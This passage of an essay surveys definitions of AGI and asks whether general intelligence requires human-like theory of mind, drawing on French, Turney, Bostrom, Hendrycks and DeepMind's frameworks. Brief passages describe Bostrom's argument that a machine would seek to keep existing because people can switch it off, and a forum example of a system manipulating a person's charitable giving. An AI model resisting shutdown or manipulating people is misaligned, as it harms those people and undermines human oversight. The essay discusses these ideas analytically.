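French thought the simplest remedy, banning subcognitive questions, was impossible because a good test of intelligence has to include questions about categories and analogies, and people answer those with the same associations that subcognitive questions probe. For example, somebody who has not eaten for ten days may put shoes in the category of food. He thought every intelligence needs some network of overlapping associations, though not necessarily the human one. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) he put the conclusion more strongly, saying that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy of ourselves" could pass.

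French's scoring rule is easier for a machine to satisfy than he seems to have realised. Suppose people's ratings typically differ from the average by 2 points, and the interrogator asks 50 questions. If she adds up the squared differences, the human player will score about 50 × 2², or 200. A machine that misses the average by 1.5 points every time will score 50 × 1.5², or 112.5, and she will take it for the human. The machine needs to know roughly what people think, but it does not need any particular person's associations. If it can learn what people think without living as they do, French's argument that a machine cannot pass is in doubt.

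### Answers from word counts

Peter Turney, a computer scientist, tried to show that a machine could learn this from text. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) he agreed with French that the Turing test is too strong and that a truly alien intellect would fail it. But he tried to answer French's questions with a program that measured how strongly two words are associated by counting how often they appear near each other on about 350 million web pages. The same method had scored 74 per cent on a test of English synonyms, where foreign applicants to American colleges averaged 64.5 per cent.

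For the teddy bear, the program counted the pages that contained "teddy" and had "bear" within ten words of something beginning with "Flu". It divided that count by the number of pages containing both "bear" and "teddy". Turney did the same for the actress and for an accountant in a film starring the comedian W. C. Fields, then rescaled the three fractions to run from 1 to 10. He allowed himself one attempt per question, to avoid adjusting the method until he liked the answers.

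| "Flugly" as a name for | Matching pages | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 1 of 12,216 | 1 |
| An accountant in a film | 4 of 21,682 | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 421 of 508,833 | 10 |

This is the order French had predicted. The program also rated coconut shells as better musical instruments than radios, and radios as better ones than banana peels. But the evidence behind some of the ratings was thin. The one page for the actress was about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board, and matched because of the word "Fluid". When asked about smells, the program gave a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor 5 out of 10 each because it had found nothing about either and 5 was the default. Turney's only evidence that the answers were human-like was an informal survey, and he acknowledged that a proper comparison would need many more people.

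French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, had 26 students rate lawyers as various things and ran the same questions through Turney's method. The students thought lawyers most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program rated lawyers as slimeballs at 1.06 out of 10, slightly lower than as kangaroos. It also rated John the best of twenty names for both a father and a mother, and its father and mother ratings across all the names had a correlation of 0.99. Pages that mention fathers tend to mention mothers too, and the program had no other information about which names suit which parent.

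These failures are convincing as criticism of the program. French and Labiouse then argued that a better program would not help either. Their interrogator knows the latest methods in AI, so before the test she would try her questions on the program and keep only the ones it got wrong. The machine could pass only when no such questions were left. This test is much harder than the one French described in 1990, and a machine could fail it even if it understood people as well as most people do.

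Language models also learn from text, but they learn far more than which words appear close together, including facts such as that fathers are men. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which has no body and no childhood, passed a Turing test run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Participants judged it to be human more often than they did the actual humans. This is difficult to reconcile with French's claim that only something with human experience could pass, though he could reply that ordinary participants do not arrive with a prepared list of average ratings. By 2012 he had softened the claim, writing in *Science* that if researchers recorded everything that millions of people saw, heard and said, it might not be far-fetched for a machine to build a network of associations similar enough to pass.

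His other claim, that human-like intelligence is only one kind, does not depend on whether machines can pass, and the GPT-4.5 experiment supports it. The researchers had told the model to write casually, make typos and be bad at maths, so it seemed more human by hiding some of its abilities. In another article from 2012, French said he would be perfectly happy with a machine that told him it was a computer and asked him not to bring up falling off a bicycle. Such a machine would lose the imitation game in its first sentence, but losing would not show how intelligent it was.

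### Having human goals and knowing them

A person can know that a friend enjoys jokes about divorce without enjoying them herself. In the same way, an AGI could know about human goals without sharing them, so the claim that it need not have human goals is much easier to defend than the claim that it need not know about them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the end is. A very intelligent machine might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate more digits of π. An alien would probably care about food, injury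 or its young because it would have evolved, but a machine need not care about any of these. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal than one with human-like values.

He illustrated the usual mistake with an example from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found her attractive and apparently did not consider whether an insect would.

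Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully understood morality would be moved to act on it, in which case a sufficiently intelligent machine might come to share some of our goals. Bostrom replied that a machine could be excellent at prediction and planning and still lack whatever else it takes to grasp moral facts. He did allow some exceptions to his orthogonality thesis, one being that a very unintelligent system might not be able to have very complex goals, because they would take up too much memory. This exception supports the view that a first general intelligence need not understand human goals. Those goals are complicated, and entry-level AGI is by definition the weakest kind, so it is the least likely to have enough memory for them.

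The thesis does not settle whether an intelligent machine would understand people, though Bostrom's definition of intelligence suggests that it would, because people are among the things a planner may have to predict. The machine that calculates digits of π, for example, needs electricity, and people can switch it off. Bostrom also argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as continuing to exist, because these help with almost any goal. A machine that depends on people therefore has a reason to learn what annoys them, even if it cares little about them. A machine running unattended on a distant moon would not have this reason, and a machine that does have it may still be unable to learn. Bostrom noted that even a superintelligent agent might not be fully competent in every domain, so one could be excellent at engineering and still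 fail to understand people.

### Influencing people without representing their minds

A machine might also get along with people without having a theory of mind. People have long been able to influence others without referring to their beliefs or feelings. For example, buyers tend to offer more if the seller names a high number before asking for an offer, and a machine could discover this by trial and error. In an online discussion among people interested in AI safety, one participant concluded that any system able to see which states of affairs lead to which others could manipulate humans, even if it had no concept of manipulation.

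The participant gave the example of Steve, who gives more to charity on days when he sees a red light blinking before nine in the morning. One machine predicts this because it represents Steve's belief that the light is a message from God to be more generous. Another has only recorded that his donations rise by 20 per cent on such days. To increase his donations, both machines would show him a blinking red light at half past eight.

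Suppose that on Monday evening an electrician tells Steve that the light comes from a faulty smoke alarm. The first machine predicts that the effect will vanish on Tuesday. The second still predicts an extra 20 per cent and will need several mornings of wrong predictions to correct itself. It is like a child who has always seen Sally find her chocolate and does not know that Anne moved it. The second machine would also struggle to predict Steve's answer if somebody asked why he gave the money.

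The second machine could do better if it had records of thousands of people who learned that some sign was not from God. It might then predict both Tuesday's donation and Steve's explanation. But when another participant asked whether a system that could do this would still lack a theory of mind, the participant who had given the example said no, and that describing it that way would not be helpful. So the argument holds for machines that deal with people in familiar situations, like the software that predicted who would laugh at which joke. It is weakest for unfamiliar situations, and the ability to handle those is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

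### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that minds can be placed on a line from less to more intelligent, with humans at a particular point. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. For any formula that reduces them to a single score, an equally plausible formula gives a very different score. For example, scores on Legg and Hutter's measure depend on an arbitrary choice of reference computer.

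Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. It may be familiar outwardly, in what it does, or inwardly, in how it does it. The Turing test measures only outward familiarity, and only in conversation. They expect AI to remain strange, with abilities far above ours alongside errors that hardly any human would make. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They point out that people fall for optical illusions, which must seem just as silly to anything that isn't fooled by them. Yet nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

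Failing to notice that Ruth is upset could be an error of this kind. On this view, the error would not show that a machine lacks general intelligence, just as a high IQ test score would not show that it has general intelligence. It is also anthropocentric, on this view, to insist on the tasks and surroundings that humans favour. For example, it would be unfair to judge human intelligence by our inability to talk to dolphins by echolocation.

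Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes a standard view that an AGI must behave indistinguishably from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Schneider observed that today's chatbots already exceed people in some respects, so even if developers fixed all the chatbots' weaknesses, they would also have to make them worse in other ways to meet this standard. She warned that people who don't expect superintelligence until a machine acts just like us may be caught off guard.

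Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also argued, in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, that general intelligence does not require similarity to humans. They reasoned that we would not demand such similarity of intelligent aliens, so we should not demand it of machines. Unlike Chilson and Schwitzgebel, they said which systems qualify, and concluded that current language models do. These models don't easily support the claim that a general intelligence can do without understanding people, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and feel.

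Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view raises a different problem for the second position. If general intelligence has no definite threshold, there is no weakest system that meets it, and so no fact about whether that system must understand people. They call a system generally intelligent if it can achieve a broad enough range of goals in a broad enough range of environments, relative to the goals and environments of interest. Few of those environments need to include anyone like Ruth if the machine designs antennas or searches for proofs, but nearly all of them do if it is supposed to take over Tom's job.

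## The case for requiring ordinary human social understanding

Under the third, intermediate position, a machine that took over Tom's job would have to notice that Ruth was upset, as most of her colleagues could, but it would not have to find his joke funny. This standard is far below strongly superhuman theory of mind, but it would still exclude a machine that was excellent at engineering and hopeless with people.

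### Why understanding people might be part of general intelligence

Suppose the head of the firm asks Tom to tidy up a client's file because the auditors are coming on Thursday. Tom knows that she wants him to put the receipts in order and chase the missing signatures. He also knows that she doesn't want him to delete the awkward invoices, even though that would make the file tidier. She mentioned none of this, and she could never have listed everything she didn't want. Tom works it out from what she is trying to achieve and what she assumes he already knows.

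Nearly every machine that takes instructions has to work out what people mean by them, even one that only designs antennas. An engineer could give it a complete technical specification, but then the engineer, not the machine, has worked out what the customer meant.

A machine could learn the usual meaning of common requests from examples. Cuzzolin argues that theory of mind is most valuable in rare situations, where examples are few, because people's behaviour reveals only part of what goes on in their minds. Theory of mind also helps explain why somebody did something, which a program that only extrapolates from past behaviour cannot do. But Cuzzolin treats how theory of mind helps in rare situations as an open question. If people build it from experience, it is not obvious why it should help them in situations where they have little experience.

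Another argument is that work increasingly depends on social skills. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) reports that the share of the American labour force in jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points between 1980 and 2012. The share in jobs that required a lot of mathematics but less interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Deming's explanation is that colleagues gain by trading tasks, and that social skills make trading easier. If Ruth is quick with tax returns and Tom is quick with payroll, both save time by swapping, provided that each can tell what the other needs and nobody takes offence.

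Ben Weidmann and Deming tested the effect of social skills more directly in *Team Players* (2021). They randomly assigned each person to several small groups in turn and compared each group's results with what its members' individual scores predicted. Some people consistently made their groups do better than predicted. They were better than others at recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, but their IQs were no higher.

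This is good evidence that social understanding is useful at work, but many useful traits, such as physical strength, are not part of general intelligence. The participants also worked with other humans, whereas a team of machines might coordinate by exchanging files. The evidence therefore matters most to people who define AGI by the jobs it can do.

A third argument is that humans become intelligent largely through other people. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Brenden Lake and colleagues, 2017) counts intuitive psychology among the abilities that let people learn so quickly. Even infants distinguish agents from objects and expect agents to pursue goals. One of the paper's examples is Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes while avoiding birds and other hazards. After about 924 hours of play, DeepMind's AI system DQN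 reached less than 10 per cent of human-level performance, as set by a professional gamer with about two hours of practice. A person who watches an expert play for a few minutes can see the expert avoid the birds and infer that they are dangerous, without having to hit one.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children a long series of tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better on tests of communication and learning from a demonstration. This suggests that humans later outperform other apes partly because they can learn from each other. However, humans ran all the tests, and a chimpanzee might have learned more from another chimpanzee.

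Children seem to develop theory of mind over several years of varied dealings with others. Cuzzolin notes this and concludes that a machine should keep updating its understanding of people rather than acquire it once. Cuzzolin also recommends that a machine with no evidence about someone start by simulating that person with its own reasoning, which is good advice only if the machine thinks roughly as people do.

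Machines need not become intelligent the way humans did, as the example of birds and aeroplanes showed. Language models learned most of what they know without watching people play games. But they learned it from text that people wrote, and understanding a text usually requires some idea of what its author meant. Lake and colleagues were also describing how to build machines that learn as efficiently as people, not what a machine needs to count as an AGI.

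### A definition that gives theory of mind two points in a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a machine with at least the range and level of cognitive skill of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on test scores. It scores machines on ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. A machine has to score 100 per cent to be an AGI.

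Theory of mind is one of five abilities grouped under on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems without relying only on habits and familiar patterns. The table shows how many percentage points each ability is worth and the points Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | 0 | 2 |
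| Theory of mind | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 7 |

In the sample question for theory of mind, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips in it at a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The machine must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. She isn't, because she cannot see into the can. Like the child who watches Anne move Sally's chocolate, the machine must keep what it knows separate from what the character knows.

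To earn the two points, a machine must score at least 87.5 per cent on FANToM, a set of questions about conversations that not everyone has heard in full, and at least 85.4 per cent on ToMBench, which covers a wider range of social situations. Hendrycks and colleagues describe both scores as human-level and treat them as necessary but not always sufficient. They require only a typical human score for understanding others, whereas full marks for induction, which they test with visual and verbal pattern puzzles, require a score at or above the 90th percentile of people. Their definition does not support the first position, which requires strongly superhuman theory of mind.

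Other social abilities fall under different domains. General knowledge includes common sense, such as knowing that people would be angry at somebody who burned children for fun. Visual processing includes recognising facial expressions, auditory processing includes holding a conversation without long delays or constant interruptions, and speed includes quickly picking the angriest of several voices.

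An AGI must earn every point, so a machine that was perfect at everything except theory of mind would score 98 per cent and would not be an AGI. The same is true of calculus, which is also worth two points. Every ability is required, and its weight affects only how close to AGI a machine appears to be. In practice, a machine with no theory of mind would probably lose more than two points, because other abilities, such as following a film, depend on it.

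Hendrycks and colleagues require only ordinary theory of mind, but very few people could meet their whole standard, since many well-educated adults cannot do calculus, for example. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 per cent describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything they test, rather than someone with a college degree.

GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind but none for storing long-term memories, such as a grocery list from earlier in the day. By this measure, models could pass tests of social understanding before they had some other human abilities, though passing these tests is far from reacting as a human would. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but in August 2026 the website on which Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still listed only these two models.

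A total can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 per cent could have no long-term memory storage at all, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a different total to deal with this. It uses a generalised mean of the ten domain scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

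When *p* is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average, in which high scores make up for low ones. As *p* falls, the lowest scores matter more. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, using the geometric mean at *p* = 0 and replacing scores of zero with a very small number. On this measure, GPT-5 gets 24 per cent and GPT-4 gets 7 per cent.

However, this would hardly change the result for the machine that lacks only theory of mind. It scores 80 for on-the-spot reasoning and 100 for every other domain, so M(p) is 98 when *p* is 1 and still about 97.6 when *p* is −1. If theory of mind were a whole domain, the machine would have one score of zero and nine of 100. Its ordinary average would then be 90, and its score on Fourati's measure about 37. So whether the machine looks nearly complete or badly deficient depends on how the domains are divided.

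### Social cognition as a faculty of its own

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also divide intelligence into ten faculties, but they draw the boundaries differently. Eight faculties are basic, such as memory, attention and reasoning. The other two, social cognition and problem solving, are composite, meaning that they draw on several of the others at once.

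Social cognition has three parts in this framework. Social perception is reading faces, voices and body language, theory of mind is reasoning about what others believe, want and feel, and social skills are abilities such as cooperating, negotiating, persuading and deceiving. Burnell and colleagues note that persuasion and deception could be harmful, but their framework lists what a system can do. They treat how it tends to behave, including how it communicates with people, separately as its propensities. A machine could therefore have excellent social cognition without any human tastes. They also consider only what a system achieves, not how, so it need not understand people the way people do.

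The researchers propose comparing the machine with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States. These adults would do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. The researchers would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms on each of ten faculties. They propose reporting the ten results separately instead of adding them up, so that a high score in reasoning could not offset a low score in social cognition.

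Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They expect a system with poor social understanding to do badly in complex dealings with people, but say that researchers still need to demonstrate this. In the accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google lists social cognition among the five abilities with the largest gaps in evaluation and invites the public to design tests for them.

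One of their example profiles is a machine that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. Few adults would match this profile, though it may sound ordinary. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the proportion would be one in 11. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that phrases such as "better than the average human" leave open which humans, at which tasks and under what conditions. An adult who is ordinary at understanding people may be well below the median at something else, and it is just as common for an adult who is ordinary at something else to be well below the median at understanding people.

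### People who find mind-reading hard

Some people find it difficult to tell what others are thinking but are still generally intelligent. It therefore seems arbitrary to require typical social understanding of a machine.

Much of the relevant research is about autism. In 1985 Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave their version of the Sally task to 20 autistic children, and 16 failed. Most of the children with Down's syndrome in the study passed, despite scoring lower on general mental ability. Many psychologists concluded that autistic people lack a theory of mind.

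Later work suggested that this conclusion was much too strong. In 1995 Francesca Happé found that autistic children did pass such tasks, but typically only once they had the vocabulary of an average nine-year-old, while other children typically passed with that of a four-year-old. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau reviewed the evidence in 2019 and argued that the original claim had failed. They found that different tests of theory of mind often give conflicting results, and that the results depend heavily on language.

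Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, described a "double empathy problem" in a 2012 article. He argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, each has failed to grasp the other's point of view, but people usually attribute the failure to the autistic person alone. Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues found some support for this in 2016, when observers watched short videos of people reacting to something and tried to guess what had happened. The observers generally found autistic people's reactions harder to interpret.

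Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a related idea by having people pass a story along a chain. In their 2020 study, chains of autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. In a larger study published in 2025, mixed chains did as well as the others. It is therefore uncertain whether autistic and non-autistic people have particular difficulty communicating with each other, but both studies are evidence against the idea that autistic people are simply bad at communicating.

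Autistic people do have a theory of mind, so they are not examples of general intelligence without it. This reply defeats the objection as an argument for dropping theory of mind altogether, but it does not justify a pass mark at the human average. An autistic professor who scored 80 per cent on FANToM would get neither of the two points under the rules that Hendrycks and colleagues apply to machines.

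Milton's argument also gives a reason to distrust the tests. If mostly non-autistic people write the questions and decide the right answers, an autistic person's low score may partly reflect unfamiliarity with non-autistic people. A machine's low score might sometimes have the same explanation. The comparison is limited, though, because an autistic person who misreads a colleague may understand an autistic friend well. A machine can be defended in the same way only if it understands some other kind of mind.

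Another reply is that these definitions use people to set a scale for machines, not to decide which people are intelligent. A blind accountant would score zero for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. This reply avoids the insulting implication that she does. But if she is generally intelligent without visual processing, then general intelligence does not require it, and defenders of the middle position must explain why theory of mind is different. Burnell and colleagues make an exception of this kind for the senses, noting that a system may not need all of them to behave intelligently, but they make none for social cognition.

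The two cases may differ, because the accountant can learn nearly everything her colleagues know by other means, such as hearing and touch. It is harder to see how someone with no grasp at all of what other people mean could learn a language, follow instructions or benefit from a teacher. People who find mind-reading hard do all these things, which supports setting the bar below the average but not removing it. Their example also does not prove that a bar is necessary, since every human grows up among other humans and a machine might learn in a way no human could.

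A lower bar would also have to allow for different methods. Some autistic people describe working out by deliberate reasoning what others seem to understand immediately, and a colleague who doesn't realize until the afternoon why Ruth left early has still understood it. A machine might miss the look at her plate, ask someone what was wrong, learn that her divorce had just come through, and draw the right conclusion. It would then know not to repeat the joke, and perhaps that someone should speak privately to Tom, who still has no idea.

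## How definitions of AGI move the bar

A machine that can work out within hours why someone left early is an AGI by some definitions and not by others. Any definition that compares machines with humans has to specify which tasks count, which humans the machine must match, and whether it must match them on average, on most tasks or on every task. Many definitions leave at least one of these open.

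Suppose the accounting firm buys a system called Ledger. It is better than 99 per cent of mathematicians and programmers at their own work. At other mental tasks, such as writing reports, planning projects and telling what colleagues want or feel, it is slightly better than the median person who does them. But it cannot pass for human in a two-hour conversation with anyone trying to find out what it is, perhaps because it never shows impatience with the questions.

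Give Ledger a percentile on each of ten tasks: 99 for mathematics, 99 for programming, 52 for each of seven others, including reading people, and 2 for passing as human. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, describes two ways of combining such scores. One is a weighted average:

G = Σ μ(τ) × Π(τ), summed over every task τ

- μ(τ) is how often the task comes up, as a share of all tasks.
- Π(τ) is the machine's score on the task, within fixed limits on time, computing power and tools. Here it is the percentile.

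The other is the highest score the machine reaches on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the tasks, where δ is the fraction it is allowed to fail.

If the ten tasks are equally common, Ledger's average is (99 + 99 + 7 × 52 + 2)/10, or 56.4, which is above the human median of 50. Ledger also passes under a definition that allows failure on one task in ten, with a score of 52, but fails under one that allows failure on only one in twenty, with a score of 2. If the definition leaves out passing as human, Ledger passes because it scores at least 52 on every other task. If the bar is the top tenth of people at each task instead of the median, Ledger passes only mathematics and programming.

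Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop an AGI from counting as one. If passing as human made up 10.1 per cent of the tasks instead of 10 per cent, Ledger would fail slightly more than one task in ten. Its score with a one-in-ten tolerance would drop from 52 to 2, while its average would fall only from 56.4 to 56.3. This happens because Ledger sits exactly on a sharp boundary. A machine that failed only one task in a hundred would not be affected, so the result is a better argument against sharp boundaries than against definitions in general.

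### Doing people's jobs

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, understanding people matters only as far as the work requires it. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that emotional intelligence might count indirectly, for example by helping someone succeed as a chief executive. Comforting a friend would not count. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) objects that the Charter treats work that earns little as less valuable, which is a value judgement rather than a discovery about intelligence.

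The Charter does not specify which humans the system must outperform. Ledger is better than the median worker at almost every desk job, usually by a small margin, so on a generous reading it may already qualify. Morris and colleagues thought the Charter's threshold was closer to the 99th percentile of skilled adults, which Ledger reaches only in mathematics and programming.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, uses a more specific definition. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. These occupations presumably include psychotherapy, negotiation and ghostwriting, which involves imitating particular people, so an AGI would have to understand people better than most specialists do. The definition doesn't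 require strongly superhuman theory of mind, since the best psychotherapists might still outperform the AGI.

Small differences in wording can also change forecasts a lot. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date is 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since a job consists of tasks. People may think of a job as including things they might not list as tasks, such as dealing with colleagues.

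### Matching people's minds

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI and then proposed a scale. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" and "Exceptional" AGI raise the threshold to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a system that outperforms everyone is a superintelligence. "Skilled" means that the system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that group is people who are literate and fluent in English, while for understanding people it would be nearly everyone.

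The scale does not require a machine to think or feel as people do, because Morris and colleagues want definitions to concern what a system can do. They consider the Turing test insufficient because it often shows how easy it is to fool people. But they emphasise metacognition, which roughly means managing one's own thinking, and recommend testing whether a system can learn new skills, can recognise when to ask for help and has social abilities related to theory of mind. They add that a system must model its users accurately to act as those users intend. They would also test "interpersonal" intelligence, and they lean towards including persuasion and deception, since most such skills have both good and bad uses.

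Ledger probably qualifies as a Competent AGI, although one passage in the paper suggests otherwise. The paper's scale requires good performance on *most* tasks, which Ledger achieves. But Morris and colleagues also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Passing as human is such a task, though people find it so easy that they rarely think of it as one. Elsewhere, they say that the required share of tasks will be very high but probably not 100 per cent, because individual people have gaps too and are still generally intelligent. They also want the tasks to be ones that people value, and hardly anyone values being able to convince a stranger that he is human.

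Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Morris's co-authors, has long described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He has more recently called this "minimal AGI" and distinguished it from "full AGI", which would also match the exceptional achievements of human minds. Most people at Tom's lunch could see that Ruth was upset, so a minimal AGI should be able to as well, though it would not need a novelist's insight.

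Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and now runs it, has a stricter standard. He expects an AGI to handle "pretty much any cognitive task" that humans can, including exceptional humans. He has suggested training a system only on what physicists knew before Einstein's theory of relativity and seeing whether it arrives at the theory. For understanding people, this standard would require a novelist's insight, which is rare but within human ability.

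*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a stricter definition, by which an AI must "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". If theory of mind is a cognitive skill, even the weakest AGI then understands people better than the smartest humans do. This affects the view that reacting as a human would takes superhuman ability, because those who hold it describe a gap between a machine that can do this and entry-level AGI. Under the stricter definition, a machine with strongly superhuman theory of mind may be only a little beyond entry-level AGI, or not beyond it at all.

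### Learning quickly

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer and AI researcher François Chollet argued against measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can produce a high score on almost any known task by building in knowledge about it or adding training data. For example, OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account its initial knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differed from the old ones.

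By this measure, a child who learned to read faces from a few dozen relatives might be more intelligent than a machine that reads them equally well after seeing a billion photographs. Ledger's percentiles measure its abilities but not how it acquired them, so they can't establish whether it is generally intelligent.

Chollet did include a rudimentary understanding of others. To compare machines with people fairly, he wanted both to start with similar knowledge, and he drew on research in developmental psychology about what humans seem to know from birth or soon after. His list consists of objects and how they move, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The machine therefore starts the test with a notion of agents, as an infant would, and is scored on how efficiently it learns. Chollet also thought that a test for both humans and machines should not rely on knowledge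 that only humans acquire, which would exclude knowing that people laugh politely at jokes that hurt them.

### Passing as human

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two well-known questions about AGI. Each lists tests that a single system must pass, including a Turing test.

The question about "weakly general AI" requires a system to pass the kind of text-only test that would have earned the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs. Nobody ever won that medal. The system must also do well in school mathematics, resolve ambiguous pronouns and learn to play an old video game. The question about the "first general AI system" requires a two-hour adversarial test in which the judges try to identify the machine and both sides can send pictures and sound. That system must also answer expert questions, write programs and assemble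 a complicated model car.

In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a typical forecast of August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. These dates are partly forecasts of when a system will pass as human. If developers had good reasons to train every system to admit it was a machine, a system could do every job without either question resolving. Both questions, however, require a system to pass only as a generic human.

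### Ten verdicts on one machine

The table adds two definitions that earlier sections described, one by Legg and Hutter and one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Definition | What the machine must do | Understanding people | Passing as human | Is Ledger an AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | As far as the work requires | Not required | Depends which humans |
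| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Theory of mind among the recommended tests | Not required | Probably |
| Chollet | Learn new skills efficiently | A basic notion of agents with goals | Not required | Unknown |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Do the cognitive tasks people can typically do | Ordinary | Not mentioned | Probably |
| Hassabis | Do nearly any cognitive task humans can do | Up to the best human level | Not mentioned | No |
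| Metaculus, weakly general | Pass four tests | Enough to pass a conversation test | Required, in text | Probably not |
| Metaculus, general | Pass tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and robotics | Enough to withstand hostile questions | Required, for two hours | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert | Not required as such | No |
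| Legg and Hutter | Earn rewards in all computable environments | Carries almost no weight | Not required | No pass mark |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Get full marks in ten domains | A typical human score | Not required | No |

Ledger's ordinary understanding of people is rarely the reason it fails to qualify as AGI. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, it has enough theory of mind but fails on pattern puzzles, for which full marks require the 90th percentile. Hassabis's standard and the Forecasting Research Institute's would exclude Ledger even if it understood people better than anyone alive, because it is only average at so much else. Only the two Metaculus questions exclude it because it can't pass as human.

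Suppose Ledger's score for reading people fell from 52 to 10 and everything else stayed the same. Ledger would lose the two points for theory of mind. It would also no longer be a minimal AGI, since people can typically tell when a colleague is upset. It might still be a Competent AGI if a definition that requires "most" tasks allows two failures in ten. Burnell and colleagues would place it below the human median in social cognition. They do not set a single threshold for AGI, but they say a system would have to reach the 99th percentile in all ten faculties to match almost anyone in their sample.

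### Objections to comparing machines with humans

A human standard is only as general as humans are, and several critics think humans are not very general. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. He lists things that software can do but no unaided person seems able to learn, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke. He also quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which a person's optic nerve is cut in infancy and its million fibres are reconnected in a random order. LeCun was sure that the person would never learn to see as well as other people, although the scrambled signal would contain the same information.

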